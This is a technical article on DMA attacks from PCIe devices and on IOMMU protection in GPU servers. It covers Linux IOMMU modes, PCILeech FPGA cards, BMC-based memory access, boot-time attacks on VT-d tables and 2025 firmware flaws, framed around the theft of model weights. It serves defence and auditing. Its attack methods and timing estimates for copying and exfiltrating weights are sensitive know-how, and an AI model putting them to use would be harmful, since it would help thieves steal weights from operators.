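# DMA attacks from PCIe devices and IOMMU protection in GPU servers

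## How devices in a GPU server reach memory, and what the IOMMU does

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read and write memory without the CPU copying the data. GPUs, network cards, storage controllers and data processing units (DPUs, which are network cards with their own processors and operating system) all depend on it, because a CPU that had to copy every byte would have little time for other work. In a DMA attack, a malicious or compromised device uses DMA to read or overwrite memory unrelated to its job. On a server that runs a large AI model, that memory can include the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy of the model.

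The main defence is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), hardware that translates and checks the addresses devices use for DMA. Intel's version is VT-d, AMD's is AMD-Vi and Arm's is the SMMU. *Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell et al., 2019) describes the three as broadly similar. Engineers first built IOMMUs for virtualization, so that a host could assign a device to a single virtual machine. Operating systems adopted them as a defence later, after attackers had used FireWire, an external connector with DMA, to extract passwords and disk encryption keys from running computers. In 2012, macOS 10.8.2 became the first operating system to turn on the IOMMU by default to defend against hostile peripherals.

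How much an IOMMU protects a server depends on the operating system's settings, and one common setting leaves the host unprotected from its own devices.

### One read, from a network card to DRAM

PCI Express (PCIe) connects GPUs, network cards and drives to the CPU and to each other. Each link has exactly two ends and carries data in packets. Switches join several links into a tree. The root complex, at the top of the tree, is the part of the CPU package where PCIe traffic enters and where the IOMMU sits.

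PCIe routes memory reads and writes by address. During startup, firmware and the kernel assign every device one or more address ranges and record them in the device's base address registers (BARs). A request to an address in one of those ranges goes to that device's registers or memory. Other ranges map to the host's DRAM. According to the textbook chapter *Address Spaces & Transaction Routing* (2003), from PCI Express System Architecture, a switch port accepts, forwards or rejects each packet it receives.

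Before a network card transmits data, its kernel driver puts the data in DRAM and writes the data's address and length into a ring buffer, a circular list of work that the driver and card share. The card reads the entry and sends a memory read request. The request's header holds the address, the length, a tag for matching the reply, and a requester ID that identifies the sender. AMD's *Completer Request Descriptor Formats* defines the 16-bit ID as an eight-bit bus number, a five-bit device number and a three-bit function number (one physical card can contain several functions). Linux prints the same three numbers as, for instance, 03:00.0. A single request can read up to 1,024 four-byte words, or 4 KiB.

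The switch above the card compares the address with the ranges of its other ports, finds no match and forwards the packet upward. The root complex passes the request to the memory controller, which fetches the data. The data returns through the switch to the card in one or more separate packets, which are routed by requester ID instead of by address.

Without an IOMMU, the address in the read request is a physical address, and nothing along the path compares it with the address that the driver wrote into the ring. If the card's firmware substitutes another address, the root complex returns the data at that address. Writes are simpler because the device sends the address and data together and receives no reply.

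If the address falls inside the BAR of a GPU below the same switch, the switch can send the packet straight to that GPU without going through the root complex. This is called peer-to-peer DMA. The PCIe rules require switches to support it but make it optional for a root complex with several ports. Access Control Services (ACS), a group of PCIe settings described below, can force these packets to go up to the IOMMU first.

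### The same read through an IOMMU

Programs and the kernel use virtual addresses, which the CPU's memory management unit translates into physical addresses. Devices use bus addresses. *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide* (Miller, Henderson and Jelinek), the Linux kernel's manual for driver writers, explains how an IOMMU translates bus addresses into physical addresses. Before a driver gives a buffer to a network card, it calls a mapping function. The kernel chooses an I/O virtual address (IOVA) for the buffer, writes an entry into the card's page table that links this IOVA to the physical page, and returns the IOVA to the driver. This entry, called a mapping, also has a direction, because the card only needs to read a packet that it will transmit and only needs to write into a buffer for incoming data.

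The driver now puts the IOVA in the ring, and the card sends its read request exactly as before. At the root complex, the IOMMU takes over:

1. It searches the IOTLB, its cache of recent translations, for this device and this page. A hit supplies the physical page and its permissions at once.
2. After a miss, it uses the requester ID to find the device's page table. In VT-d's basic layout, as the open-source hypervisor Project ACRN documents it, a root table has 256 entries, one for each bus number. Each points to a second table with 256 entries, one for each combination of device and function on that bus. The entry there leads to the device's page table.
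3. It walks the page table level by level, each level narrowing the address range, until it arrives at the entry for a single page. The usual page is 4 KiB; Intel's VT-d specification also provides for pages of 2 MiB and 1 GiB.
4. It compares the request with the permission in that entry. If they agree, the IOMMU swaps the IOVA for the physical address, keeps the translation in the IOTLB and lets the request go on to DRAM.

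The IOMMU blocks a request if the device has no table, the page has no mapping or the permission is wrong. It answers a blocked read with an "Unsupported Request" error status instead of data. It drops a blocked write without notifying the device, since writes have no reply. The IOMMU can also raise an interrupt and report either fault. The Linux kernel documentation's *x86 IOMMU Support* shows that the resulting log entry gives the device's number, the address it tried to access and the reason for the fault, such as a missing write permission. An administrator who reads the log can therefore detect a device that is probing for open pages.

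When the card has sent the data, the driver removes the mapping. The kernel has to clear both the page table entry and any cached copy of it in the IOTLB. Until the cached copy is cleared, the card can still use it. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (Costa, Martins and Pinto, 2025) describes Intel's and AMD's designs as centralized, with devices sharing one IOTLB, while several Arm designs spread the cache over clusters of devices.

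Even a correctly configured IOMMU leaves gaps, and most of the cases in the following sections start from one of them. The IOMMU maps memory in whole pages, so mapping a 200-byte buffer on a 4 KiB page also exposes the other 3,896 bytes. If an operating system uses one translation table for all devices, as macOS did when Markettos and colleagues tested it, a page open to one device is open to all. According to the kernel documentation, Intel machines do not translate addresses in peer-to-peer requests or in writes to the address range that devices use to raise interrupts. A separate mechanism, interrupt remapping, checks interrupts. Some devices can also cache translations themselves, through a PCIe feature called Address Translation Services (ATS), and then send requests marked as already translated.

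### The four states of a Linux host

An IOMMU that is turned on may not confine any device. A Linux host can be in any of four states with respect to its own devices, and the IOMMU runs in three of them. Murphy (2021) defines those three in *iommu*, a patch that rewrote the kernel's configuration menu.

| State | What happens to a DMA request from the host's own device | What a hostile device can reach in host memory |
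|---|---|---|
| Off | No translation and no check | All of it |
| Passthrough | The IOMMU is on, but every address leads to the identical physical address | All of it |
| Lazy | The IOMMU translates and checks; the kernel removes old translations from the IOTLB in batches | Pages with a mapping for that device, including unrelated data on them, and for a while pages whose mapping the driver has withdrawn |
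| Strict | The IOMMU translates and checks; the kernel removes an old translation as soon as the driver withdraws the mapping | Pages with a mapping for that device, including unrelated data on them |

Passthrough mode protects host memory from the host's own network card or GPU no better than having no IOMMU. Murphy's help text describes it as giving trusted devices "unrestricted access to memory". According to a Linux commit in gem5's copy of the kernel, *Allow default domain type to be set on the kernel command line*, the mode lets the host's own DMA skip translation for speed while keeping the IOMMU available for the parts of the system that need it to isolate devices, chiefly virtual machines. An inventory tool that only checks for an active IOMMU will report such a host the same way as a strict one. Linux's boot log does distinguish them. One line gives the default type as "Translated"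 or "Passthrough", and on translated hosts another gives the policy for removing old translations as lazy or strict.

Which state a server is in depends on its CPU, its kernel build and the advice its administrator followed. Murphy's patch kept the kernel's existing defaults, which were lazy mode in kernels built with Intel or AMD IOMMU support and strict mode in others. But a kernel can include support for an Intel IOMMU and still leave it off. Li, a Baidu developer, sent a patch titled *iommu/amd* to the kernel mailing lists in March 2026. Li wrote that AMD machines usually start with the IOMMU on and in lazy mode, whereas on Intel machines it is often off. Because many manuals recommend that AMD users select passthrough to recover network and storage performance, Li proposed making it the default on AMD machines. Murphy, who works on the IOMMU code at Arm, objected that the change would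 silently make AMD systems less secure. Li's account is one developer's experience, not a survey, and Linux distributions choose their own defaults, so a machine's boot log is better evidence of its state than its CPU brand.

In the same exchange, Murphy argued that lazy mode keeps nearly all of the IOMMU's protection. Strict mode adds protection only when the kernel reuses memory that was once a legitimate DMA buffer for the same device. The section on stale translations covers how much an attacker can do while the device can still reach that memory.

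Linux has one more level of protection for devices that it classes as untrusted. It always uses strict mode for them, and it also uses bounce buffers. The kernel copies data through a separate memory area that the device can access, so the device never touches the original page or other data on that page. Linux mainly classes devices as untrusted if they are behind ports that the firmware declares external, especially Thunderbolt ports. It normally trusts a card in an internal server slot, regardless of who installed it or how.

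### Devices assigned to virtual machines

Cloud providers often give a customer's virtual machine direct control of a GPU or network card, which the IOMMU's translation tables make possible. The hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, creates a domain and attaches the device to it. Project ACRN's documentation defines a domain as an isolated environment with a subset of the host's physical memory. The virtual machine's driver programs the device with addresses that the guest system treats as physical. The IOMMU translates these to addresses in the memory the hypervisor has set aside for that machine and blocks the device from accessing any other memory.

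Li and Murphy agreed that this works even on a host in passthrough mode. One server can thus restrict a customer's GPU to the customer's own memory while the host's network card can read all of DRAM. Passthrough mode, in which the host's own devices go without translation, is easy to confuse with "PCI passthrough", a common name for assigning a device to a virtual machine, which does depend on translation.

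The arrangement also leaves the guest system unprotected from its device, because the hypervisor usually gives the device access to all of the virtual machine's memory. The guest can restrict that access only if the hypervisor provides a virtual IOMMU.

### Where the weights lie

A typical server with eight GPUs has two CPUs, each with its own DRAM and root complex. The root complexes connect to several PCIe switches, and each switch connects to a few GPUs, network cards or DPUs, and NVMe drives (flash storage attached directly to PCIe). Separate fast links, usually NVIDIA's NVLink, connect the GPUs to each other. Manufacturers put network cards and GPUs under a common switch so that data can pass between them without going through the CPU.

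A single device can appear in more than one PCIe tree. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing* lists the devices in a smaller machine, a Grace Blackwell compute node with up to four GPUs. The first four digits of each address identify the PCIe tree. One GPU is at 0009:06:00.0. The network card that serves it appears at 0000:03:00.0, in a different tree, and again at 0009:03:00.0, under the same switch as the GPU, as an interface for direct transfers. An administrator checking the card's IOMMU settings therefore needs to check both entries.

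Loading a model into a GPU server leaves its weights in several places. Software and devices handle the weights in plaintext from the first step, unless the machine uses confidential computing, in which hardware encrypts a virtual machine's memory and its traffic with the GPU.

The weights start as files on a local drive or on a storage server across the network. The drive or network card writes the files by DMA into buffers in host DRAM. Disk encryption does not protect the loaded weights, because the CPU or the drive decrypts them during loading. Linux normally keeps these pages in its page cache, which holds copies of recently read files, until it needs the memory for something else. A server with plenty of DRAM may hold a complete copy of the model long after loading. With lazy or strict translation, the drive has a mapping for each page while filling it, and no other device needs one.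 With the IOMMU off or in passthrough mode, every device in the server can read the whole cache.

GPUs fetch data from pinned memory, which consists of pages of host DRAM that the kernel does not move or swap out. To load a model, a program copies the weights into a pinned buffer, and the GPU reads them from there by DMA. The buffer generally stays mapped until the program releases it. Some programs reuse one small buffer to transfer the whole model, while others pin far more memory. If serving software keeps part of a model in host memory because it doesn't fit on the GPU, those weights remain accessible to the GPU for the entire run.

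The weights stay in plaintext in GPU memory for as long as the model is in service. Large models are spread over several GPUs. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 140 GB, or 17.5 GB on each of eight GPUs, so an attacker who can read one GPU's memory gets an eighth of the weights.

GPU memory is also designed to be accessible to other devices. NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. The driver exposes regions of that memory through the GPU's BAR, so data can go from a remote machine to the GPU without passing through host DRAM. Drives can use a similar route. The host's IOMMU can check this traffic only if the switches send it up to the root complex. NVLink traffic between GPUs does not pass through the root complex.

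### Four kinds of attacker

The IOMMU uses the requester ID in each packet to determine which memory the sending device may access. It cannot detect who controls that device, so its protection depends a good deal on how the attacker gained control of it.

Someone who inserts hardware needs physical access to the server, at the data centre or somewhere in the supply chain, but can then make the card transmit anything. Markettos and colleagues point out that such a card can report any identity and so determine which driver the kernel loads for it. It can also put another device's requester ID into its packets, unless an ACS setting makes the switch above it check the ID. If the host's IOMMU is off or in passthrough mode, the card can use plain reads instead. In lazy or strict mode, the host exposes only the memory that the loaded driver maps.

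An attack through compromised firmware in an installed device does not require physical access to the server. Markettos and colleagues give the example of a network card with a hidden function for copying data out, added at the factory or in a bad update. The card still does its job and has all the IOMMU mappings that the job requires. Translation keeps a compromised network card out of the page cache, but it cannot stop the card from copying weights that arrive through it unencrypted, or a compromised drive from copying the model file it is reading.

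An attacker may also take control of a GPU purely through software, without altering its hardware or firmware, for instance with a program that breaks out of the memory the GPU's driver assigned to it. The GPU's requests still carry its true requester ID, so the IOMMU allows them to reach any memory the driver has mapped for the GPU. This includes pinned buffers and the structures in host memory through which the GPU and its kernel driver exchange commands and results. Tampering with those structures can mislead the driver, which runs with full kernel privileges.

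When a cloud provider assigns a whole device to a tenant, the tenant has legitimate control of it. The tenant is the administrator inside the virtual machine, can install any driver and, on some hardware, can alter the device's firmware. The domain tables confine the device to the tenant's own memory, so a malicious tenant has to look for a way around them, such as peers under the same switch, forged interrupts, or translations cached on the device. Markettos and colleagues left this case out of their experiments as a related but distinct problem. The provider also has to consider the firmware after the lease ends, because alterations that survive a reset stay on the device when it goes to the next customer or back to the host.

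## An FPGA card in a host without IOMMU protection (PCILeech)

PCILeech is an open-source toolkit for reading and writing a computer's memory through a PCIe card. Ulf Frisk, a penetration tester, develops it as a hobby project. The toolkit works on hosts whose IOMMU is off or in passthrough mode, where any card can reach any address in DRAM.

The attacker plugs the card into the target and connects it by cable, usually USB, to a second computer that runs the PCILeech software. The software gives the card an address, the card sends a memory read request to the target's root complex, and the card returns the data over the cable. The target needs no driver or other software for this because its CPU isn't involved in the exchange.

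### From 4 GB to all of memory

PCILeech originally relied on the USB3380, a chip that bridges USB and PCIe. The chip can send only 32-bit addresses, so it can reach only the first 4 GB of memory, or about 0.2% of a server with 2 TB. To read the rest, PCILeech first had to insert a kernel module (code that runs with the operating system's full privileges) into the target's memory. The chip was also unstable, and a failed DMA request could lock it up, according to Frisk's December 2017 talk *Public FPGA based DMA Attacking*.

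A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can define, so an FPGA card can send any PCIe packet its owner designs, including requests with 64-bit addresses. *PCILeech FPGA released!* (Firmware Security, October 2017) announced the FPGA version of PCILeech and noted that it could reach all of the target's memory without a kernel module on the target. The board that Frisk presented that December cost $561 with its USB adapter and copied memory at 75 MB/s, half the speed of the $195 USB3380 board.

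The new hardware also made an attack harder to discover afterwards. A forensic examiner can find a kernel module in memory, but a card that only reads memory leaves the target's software unchanged.

### Who uses it, and what they have shown

Frisk lists researchers, penetration testers, governments and game cheaters among PCILeech's users in the description of a later conference talk. Cheaters like it because the cheating program runs on the second computer, where the game's anti-cheat software cannot inspect it. Forensic examiners can use Frisk's companion program, MemProcFS, which presents memory as files.

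In his 2017 talk, Frisk located and changed the kernel of a running Linux machine, opened its file system and edited its password file. *IOMMU and DMA attacks* (Delaunay, 2020) describes a smaller change that worked on both Windows and Linux, altering a few bytes of the login check in memory so that it accepted any password. At the time, Linux left the IOMMU off by default, as did Windows unless its virtualization-based security was active. macOS had the IOMMU on by default, and attacking it required a different method.

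Synacktiv, the French security company where Delaunay worked, also used DMA in a paid test of a Windows 10 machine that had no easy way in through software. The USB3380 card cost $150 to $200, and the testers had three days for the technical work. In *Direct Memory Access (DMA) attacks. Risks, techniques, and mitigations in hardware hacking*, Rabin (2024) put an FPGA card into a Dell desktop running Kali Linux, copied the desktop's memory and wrote a file to its live file system. The method needs only a PCIe slot and a host that does not confine the card, and a GPU server can have both.

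### How long a terabyte takes

The README for ufrisk's *PCILeech* (ufrisk is Frisk's GitHub account name) lists speeds of 190 to 220 MB/s for most current FPGA cards. If a server's DRAM held 1 TB of weights, enough for 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, a card running at 190 MB/s would take about 88 minutes to read them.

| Route | Rate | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| FPGA board of 2017 | 75 MB/s | 3 h 42 min |
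| Most current FPGA cards | 190–220 MB/s | 76–88 min |
| Fastest card in the README | 1,000 MB/s | 17 min |
| 400 Gb/s network card | 50 GB/s | 20 s |
| PCIe Gen5 x16 link | 63 GB/s | 16 s |

The last two rows are theoretical maximums, and real transfers would be somewhat slower. Each of the link's 16 Gen5 lanes carries 32 Gb/s, and 128 of every 130 bits are data, which comes to 63 GB/s before subtracting packet headers. The README's figures depend on the second computer. If that computer runs Linux, the README lists roughly 90 MB/s for FPGA cards, and the copy would take about three hours.

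The FPGA cards are slow because they use narrow PCIe links and pass everything through USB or a similar cable. A compromised network card already has a fast link, so on an unprotected host it could read the same terabyte in well under a minute. An operator therefore cannot count on a bulk copy lasting long enough for someone to notice it.

These times cover only reading the weights. A 400 Gb/s network card can move a terabyte of weights to another machine in the same cluster in 20 seconds, but the thief still has to get them out of the building. Sending a terabyte takes 2 hours 13 minutes over a 1 Gb/s outbound connection and 22 hours at 100 Mb/s. A limit on outbound traffic can therefore slow down a thief who has already read everything. It doesn't stop theft with a PCILeech card, because the card sends data over its own cable to a laptop that someone can carry out.

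The thief also has to reassemble cached files from the raw copy, because Linux scatters their pages across physical memory. The kernel's tables show the order of the pages, and the card can copy those tables too.

An attacker may not need the terabyte if they can find a disk encryption key or a login credential in memory. A disk key is typically 32 or 64 bytes long, and a thief can use it to decrypt a stolen drive or a copied disk image. With a credential for the storage server, the attacker can download the model as an ordinary user would, from another machine and at a convenient time. Finding such a secret in memory takes longer than copying it, but the secret is so small that limits on outbound traffic won't stop the attacker from sending it out of the building.

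Small writes to memory can do even more damage, so a card's speed is a poor guide to the harm it can cause. Delaunay's altered login check gave access to the whole machine, and a change to the kernel lets the attacker run code with full privileges. That code can read the weights, wait for new ones and send them out through the server's own network card.

### What an enabled IOMMU does to the card

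A plain PCILeech card has no driver on the target and therefore no mappings, so the IOMMU blocks all its requests in lazy or strict mode. The card can be identified from the kernel log. According to Frisk's README, the toolkit does not work if the operating system uses the IOMMU.

The README also says that recent versions of Windows and Linux block DMA by default, but Rabin wrote in 2024 that many Linux distributions were still vulnerable in their default configuration. Rabin's warning is the safer guide for a server, because Linux normally trusts internal cards and administrators often select passthrough mode.

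Even with IOMMU translation on, an attacker's card can still act before the operating system starts, or pose as a real device so that the kernel loads a driver and maps memory for it. Later sections cover both methods.

### Physical controls and device inventory

Locks, cameras and escorts make it harder to reach a slot. In most servers, inserting a card also requires shutting the machine down, which causes an outage that the operator should notice. The shutdown clears DRAM, so the card can't read the model from memory until the server loads it again. The server manufacturer HPE lists other measures in a January 2024 security brief, including a switch that detects when the chassis is opened and a lock on the server's configuration.

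*PicoDMA* (Sandin, 2019) presented a DMA implant with its own radio, so the attacker needs no cable or nearby laptop and may have to visit only once. A guard looking for unfamiliar equipment attached to a server would see nothing. Stolen data sent by radio would also bypass the data centre's network monitoring, although a radio is better suited to sending keys and passwords than terabytes of weights.

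Operators can detect a card that guards missed by recording which PCIe devices each server should have and comparing that record with what the server finds at every start. The comparison has to include M.2 sockets as well as full-size slots, because Frisk's 2017 slides show PCIe in both forms. It also relies on each device identifying itself accurately. In *Lights Out*, Moore (2026) found the same weakness in the separate bus that servers use to monitor their components. The server accepts each part's description of itself without checking a signature, so a counterfeit or second-hand part can report false information.

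SPDM, a protocol for authenticating hardware components, addresses this problem by having a device sign a fresh challenge with its private key. A card that has only copied another device's ID number cannot do this. HPE's brief includes SPDM among its servers' security features, and a later HPE document lists certificate management for SPDM devices as new in iLO 6, a version of HPE's management controller. SPDM protects a server only if the operator requires every device to authenticate and rejects those that cannot.

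### An attack through a component already installed

Keeping people from bringing cards into a data centre does not rule out attacks on a server's memory. In 2018, three researchers took control of a server's memory through its baseboard management controller (BMC), without inserting anything. The BMC is a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators restart the server, see its screen and install software remotely.

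In *Subverting your server through its BMC* (2018), Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny studied iLO4, the management controller in HPE's ProLiant Gen8 and Gen9 servers. iLO4 has its own Arm processor, memory, operating system and network port, as well as a direct connection to the PCIe bus. It runs even when the server is off. A flaw in its web server, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, let anyone who could reach the controller over the network run code on it without a password.

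The researchers then looked for a way from the controller to the host and found that HPE's own firmware could read host memory while handling hardware error records. It did this through a 16 MB window into host memory, which software on the controller could move. By moving the window, the researchers could read and write almost any physical address. They used this access to change the kernel of an up-to-date Ubuntu host and run their own code there. Ubuntu patches would not have prevented the attack, because the flaw was in the controller.

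Synacktiv's *Using your BMC as a DMA device* later connected PCILeech to a modified iLO4. Reading ran at about 1 MB/s, so a terabyte would take 11.6 days, and writing was slower. The toolkit still found the Linux kernel in memory and had its own module running there after 2 minutes and 38 seconds. Reading small amounts of memory can be just as useful. *Defeating NotPetya from your iLO4* (Czarny, Gazet and Guinet, 2019) used access to the host's memory to undo the disk encryption of NotPetya, a destructive malware program. A thief could look for a disk key in the same way.

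HPE released a fix in May 2017 and published a security bulletin that August. When Périgaud and colleagues scanned the public internet in January 2018, they found about 3,800 iLO4 controllers, and by their version counts two-thirds still lacked the fix. The researchers also showed that an attacker could install altered firmware that survived reinstalling the operating system, because nothing checked the signature of the controller's first-stage code. HPE added a hardware check in the next version, iLO5, but Synacktiv reports that the same team later found a way to bypass its secure boot.

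The result may not hold for every manufacturer. In *iDRACKAR, integrated Dell Remote Access Controller's Kind Approach to the RAM*, Iooss (2019) searched Dell's iDRAC 8 for a similar path and had not found one by April 2019, although the analysis of one microcontroller was unfinished. In a 2026 talk, Moore credited Iooss's work with reaching host memory on iDRAC, but the article does not claim this, so the Dell case remains uncertain. Moore counted 83,659 controllers exposed on the public internet and noted that in June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC controller firmware to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

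An enabled IOMMU should restrict a controller's DMA, because the controller's requests pass through the root complex like those of any other device. A log in the Linux kernel report *Bug 70371* shows the IOMMU on an HP DL380 Gen8 blocking a read by the iLO4's PCIe function. This is good evidence that the IOMMU checks the iLO4's requests, but it is not a test of the 2018 attack. Firmware can also require certain memory regions to stay mapped for particular devices, which would leave those regions open to the devices even with translation on. Red Hat's *Multiple messages "Device is ineligible for IOMMU domain attach..."* records such a requirement on Gen8 and Gen9 servers, where it prevents administrators from assigning the affected devices to virtual machines.

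The IOMMU also doesn't affect a controller's ordinary functions. Someone who controls an iLO4 can restart the server from a disk image of their choice and read any unencrypted drive. In *Riding the lightning*, Perigaud, Gazet and Czarny (2019) say they looked for a quieter route through memory partly because restarting a server is conspicuous. They and Iooss recommend putting management controllers on a dedicated network, and Iooss also recommends keeping the firmware up to date and turning off unused services.

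## Attacks during boot, before the IOMMU is on

The IOMMU is off when a server powers up, even if Linux will later run it in strict mode. Until software blocks DMA, a malicious card can reach all of memory, as PCILeech can on an unprotected host. The weights are usually not in DRAM yet, so the attacker gains little by reading memory and far more by writing to it. A device that changes the firmware or the kernel in memory during boot can control the software that later loads the weights, and turning on the IOMMU afterwards does not undo the change.

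### From reset to a running IOMMU

Most servers start with firmware that follows the UEFI standard. *A Tour Beyond BIOS*, a white paper by Intel engineers Yao, Zimmer and Zeng, explains how such firmware can block DMA. Intel published it in January 2015 and updated it in October 2017, according to Firmware Security's *Intel Whitepaper updated* (2017).

During boot, DMA depends largely on bus mastering, a device's ability to start memory requests by itself. One bit in the device's configuration turns bus mastering on. PCIe bridges, which include root ports and switch ports, have a similar bit. When a bridge's bit is off, the bridge does not forward memory requests from the devices below it.

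| Stage | What limits DMA | What a device could change with lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Devices do not yet have the bus numbers they need for valid requests | Nothing |
| Early firmware, which sets up DRAM | Bus mastering off in the bridges, or protected memory regions, if the firmware uses them | Firmware code and data in DRAM |
| Device enumeration and firmware drivers | The IOMMU, if the firmware turns it on; otherwise nothing once the bridges allow bus mastering | Firmware drivers, the code that checks signatures, the boot loader |
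| Hand-over to the operating system | Often nothing, because firmware may turn its own protection off here | The boot loader and the kernel |
| Kernel start | Nothing, unless the firmware's protection is still on | The kernel and the IOMMU's own tables |
| IOMMU driver running | The kernel's mappings, in lazy or strict mode | Pages mapped for that device |

A device gets its bus and device numbers when the firmware first scans the bus. From then on it can send valid DMA requests, long before the kernel loads. The firmware cannot block them all, because it needs DMA to read the boot loader from a drive or the network. The firmware's drivers manage the devices until hand-over, when the boot loader or kernel calls the UEFI function ExitBootServices. Interrupt remapping also starts late, which the section on forged interrupts covers.

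### An attack on a laptop with verified firmware

Checking the firmware before it runs does not prevent these attacks, because a device can change the copy in DRAM after the check. Eclypsium's *Direct Memory Access Attacks* (2020) demonstrates this on an HP ProBook 640 G4. The laptop had VT-d enabled, and a separate controller verified the firmware before the CPU executed its first instruction. Eclypsium replaced the wireless card with an FPGA board, changed memory during boot and ran its own code.

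HP had not considered DMA attacks when it designed that generation of its firmware protection. The next generation covered Thunderbolt ports, and in January 2020 HP released an update that could also cover internal slots. Eclypsium tested the update on another laptop with PCILeech, the usual tool for such tests. The attack still worked reliably through an internal M.2 slot when the protection was set to "Thunderbolt only", but every attempted read failed when the setting also included PCIe expansion cards. Eclypsium acknowledged that the new setting might have shortened the period of exposure instead of eliminating it.

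GPU servers have their network cards, GPUs and drives in internal slots, so a setting that covers only external ports would not protect these servers. Eclypsium says servers are as exposed as laptops, but it tested only the HP machines and a Dell laptop that allowed DMA over Thunderbolt during boot by default.

Eclypsium also describes an attack that needs no physical access. Malware that already controls a host could use a vulnerable driver to install altered firmware on a network card, which would then attack during the next boot. Eclypsium did not report testing this attack. It fits a data centre better than the laptop experiments do, because the card is already in the server and, once the firmware is altered, the attack needs only a restart.

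### Changing the IOMMU's tables before it starts

A device can also use the time before the IOMMU is activated to gain permanent access through it. In *Bypassing IOMMU Protection against I/O Attacks*, Morgan et al. (2016) identified a weakness in how the Linux VT-d driver starts the hardware.

The driver builds VT-d's root table and the tables below it in ordinary DRAM, gives the IOMMU the root table's address and then turns on translation. On the machine the French team studied, nothing protected the tables from DMA until then. The firmware had enabled bus mastering in the bridges for every device, mainly for compatibility with kernels that did not handle the setting themselves.

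The malicious device writes a false table to unused memory. This table gives the device passthrough access to all of memory. The device then keeps overwriting the root table's entry for its own bus, so that the entry points to the false table when translation starts. The attack doesn't change the kernel's code, so a check of that code would not detect it.

Two properties of Linux made the attack easier to time. The driver moved each table entry from the CPU's cache to DRAM immediately after writing it, so the device had longer to access the complete tables. The root table also had the same physical address at every boot if the hardware, firmware and kernel were unchanged.

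The team first simulated the device with a small hypervisor, then built it on an FPGA card. The target was a Dell Precision T1700 workstation running Linux 4.3.4, with firmware from December 2013. After Linux turned on the IOMMU, the card altered a system call in the running kernel to give an ordinary program administrator rights.

The attack works only if the firmware leaves DMA open until the kernel starts and the attacker controls a device on the PCIe bus. The attacker must also know the machine's hardware and kernel version well enough to predict where the tables will be. The researchers considered this realistic in organizations that buy many identical machines. GPU clusters fit that description, and anyone with administrator access to one server could learn the layout of the others.

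The attack may also cause a visible fault. If the kernel gives the device addresses that the IOMMU is supposed to translate, a false passthrough table makes the IOMMU treat them as physical addresses, and the device's normal driver will probably fail. An operator would see a broken network card and restart the server, but the attacker might already have changed the kernel by then.

The team proposed that Linux place the tables in memory that the hardware already protects from DMA. That would block this attack, but a device with open access could instead change the kernel so that it never turns on the IOMMU. The team therefore preferred to keep bus mastering off in the bridges during early boot. The experiment used a single workstation and a kernel that is now about ten years old, so it does not establish how current servers behave.

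### Boards that reported protection they had not turned on

Firmware that enables the IOMMU early should prevent the French attack. In December 2025, four motherboard manufacturers acknowledged that the firmware on some of their boards had not enabled it early. Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of the game company Riot Games had found the flaw while working on software that detects cheating with DMA cards.

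The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published the details on 17 December in *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025). The settings menu on affected boards showed DMA protection as enabled, and the firmware set a flag indicating protection in the table that tells the operating system about the machine's IOMMUs. But according to CERT/CC, the firmware had not set up the IOMMU's page tables, and translation was inactive until the operating system took over.

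The operating system has no simple way to detect a DMA attack that happened during boot. Once its driver turns on the IOMMU, the machine looks the same as one that was protected throughout. Al-Sharifi notes that a fully loaded system cannot rule out that a device injected code earlier.

The vendors' fixes are firmware updates, in some cases followed by a settings change. TWCERT/CC's *MSI|Motherboard* (2025), a notice from Taiwan's computer emergency response centre, lists the affected MSI chipsets. The other entries below come from the manufacturers' own statements.

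| Manufacturer | Identifier | Affected boards | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASUS | CVE-2025-11901 | 13 Intel chipsets from the 400 to 700 series, including W480, W680 and W790 | Update, then select "Enable with Full Protection" |
| GIGABYTE | CVE-2025-14302 | Intel 600 to 800 series; AMD 600 and 800 series and TRX50 | Released, except for TRX50, which was due in early 2026 |
| MSI | CVE-2025-14303 | Intel 600 and 700 series | Update to the latest version |
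| ASRock | CVE-2025-14304 | Intel 500 to 800 series | Released for 600 to 800; 500 series in progress |

Installing the update may not be enough, because ASRock's *UEFI Firmware bug prevents IOMMU initialization on certain motherboards* (2025) also directs owners to a separate option for DMA protection before boot.

The records differ on some details. GIGABYTE's *Vulnerability in UEFI Firmware Modules Prevents IOMMU Initialization on Certain Motherboards* (2025) lists updates for AMD boards, while CERT/CC describes GIGABYTE's flaw as affecting Intel chipsets. NVD's *CVE-2025-11901 Detail*, the US vulnerability database's entry for ASUS, has a slightly different chipset list and describes the problem as "uncontrolled resource consumption", so an administrator who searches only for "IOMMU" could miss it.

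GIGABYTE, ASRock and TWCERT/CC all rate the severity as medium, at 6.8 out of 10, assuming an attacker with physical access. The rating probably understates the risk from a network card with compromised firmware, which could exploit the same gap without the attacker having physical access. The US agency CISA had found no exploitation of the ASUS flaw as of 17 December, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025).

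Most of the affected boards are for desktops, and a few are for workstations. The closest evidence about servers is TWCERT/CC's *ASRock, ASRockRack, ASRockInd|Motherboard* (2025), which includes ASRock's server subsidiary, ASRock Rack, among the affected manufacturers. However, it covers the same Intel 500 to 800 series chipsets, which typical eight-GPU servers with two CPUs don't use.

Supermicro, a large server manufacturer, told CERT/CC its firmware did not have the ASUS or GIGABYTE flaw. Its status for the other two identifiers is "unknown". Dell, HPE and Lenovo are listed as "unknown" for all four, which means CERT/CC had no statement from them. AMI, whose firmware many manufacturers build on, said the fault was outside its code. These replies provide no evidence that large GPU servers have the flaw, but they are not tests of server firmware.

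Operators can ask for a test of whether DMA protection is active during boot. The open-source firmware project Dasharo checks the firmware's boot log for evidence that protection was active earlier in the boot, instead of relying on the menu setting. A stronger test would be to put an FPGA card in an internal slot and attempt DMA reads throughout the boot, as Eclypsium did.

### What firmware can do before the kernel starts

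The simplest protection is to keep bus mastering off. Firmware has to do this in a bridge above the device, because a malicious device can ignore the bus-mastering bit in its own configuration. Yao and colleagues point out that this blocks DMA from every device below the bridge, usually including the drive that holds the operating system. It therefore works best during early boot, before the firmware needs those devices.

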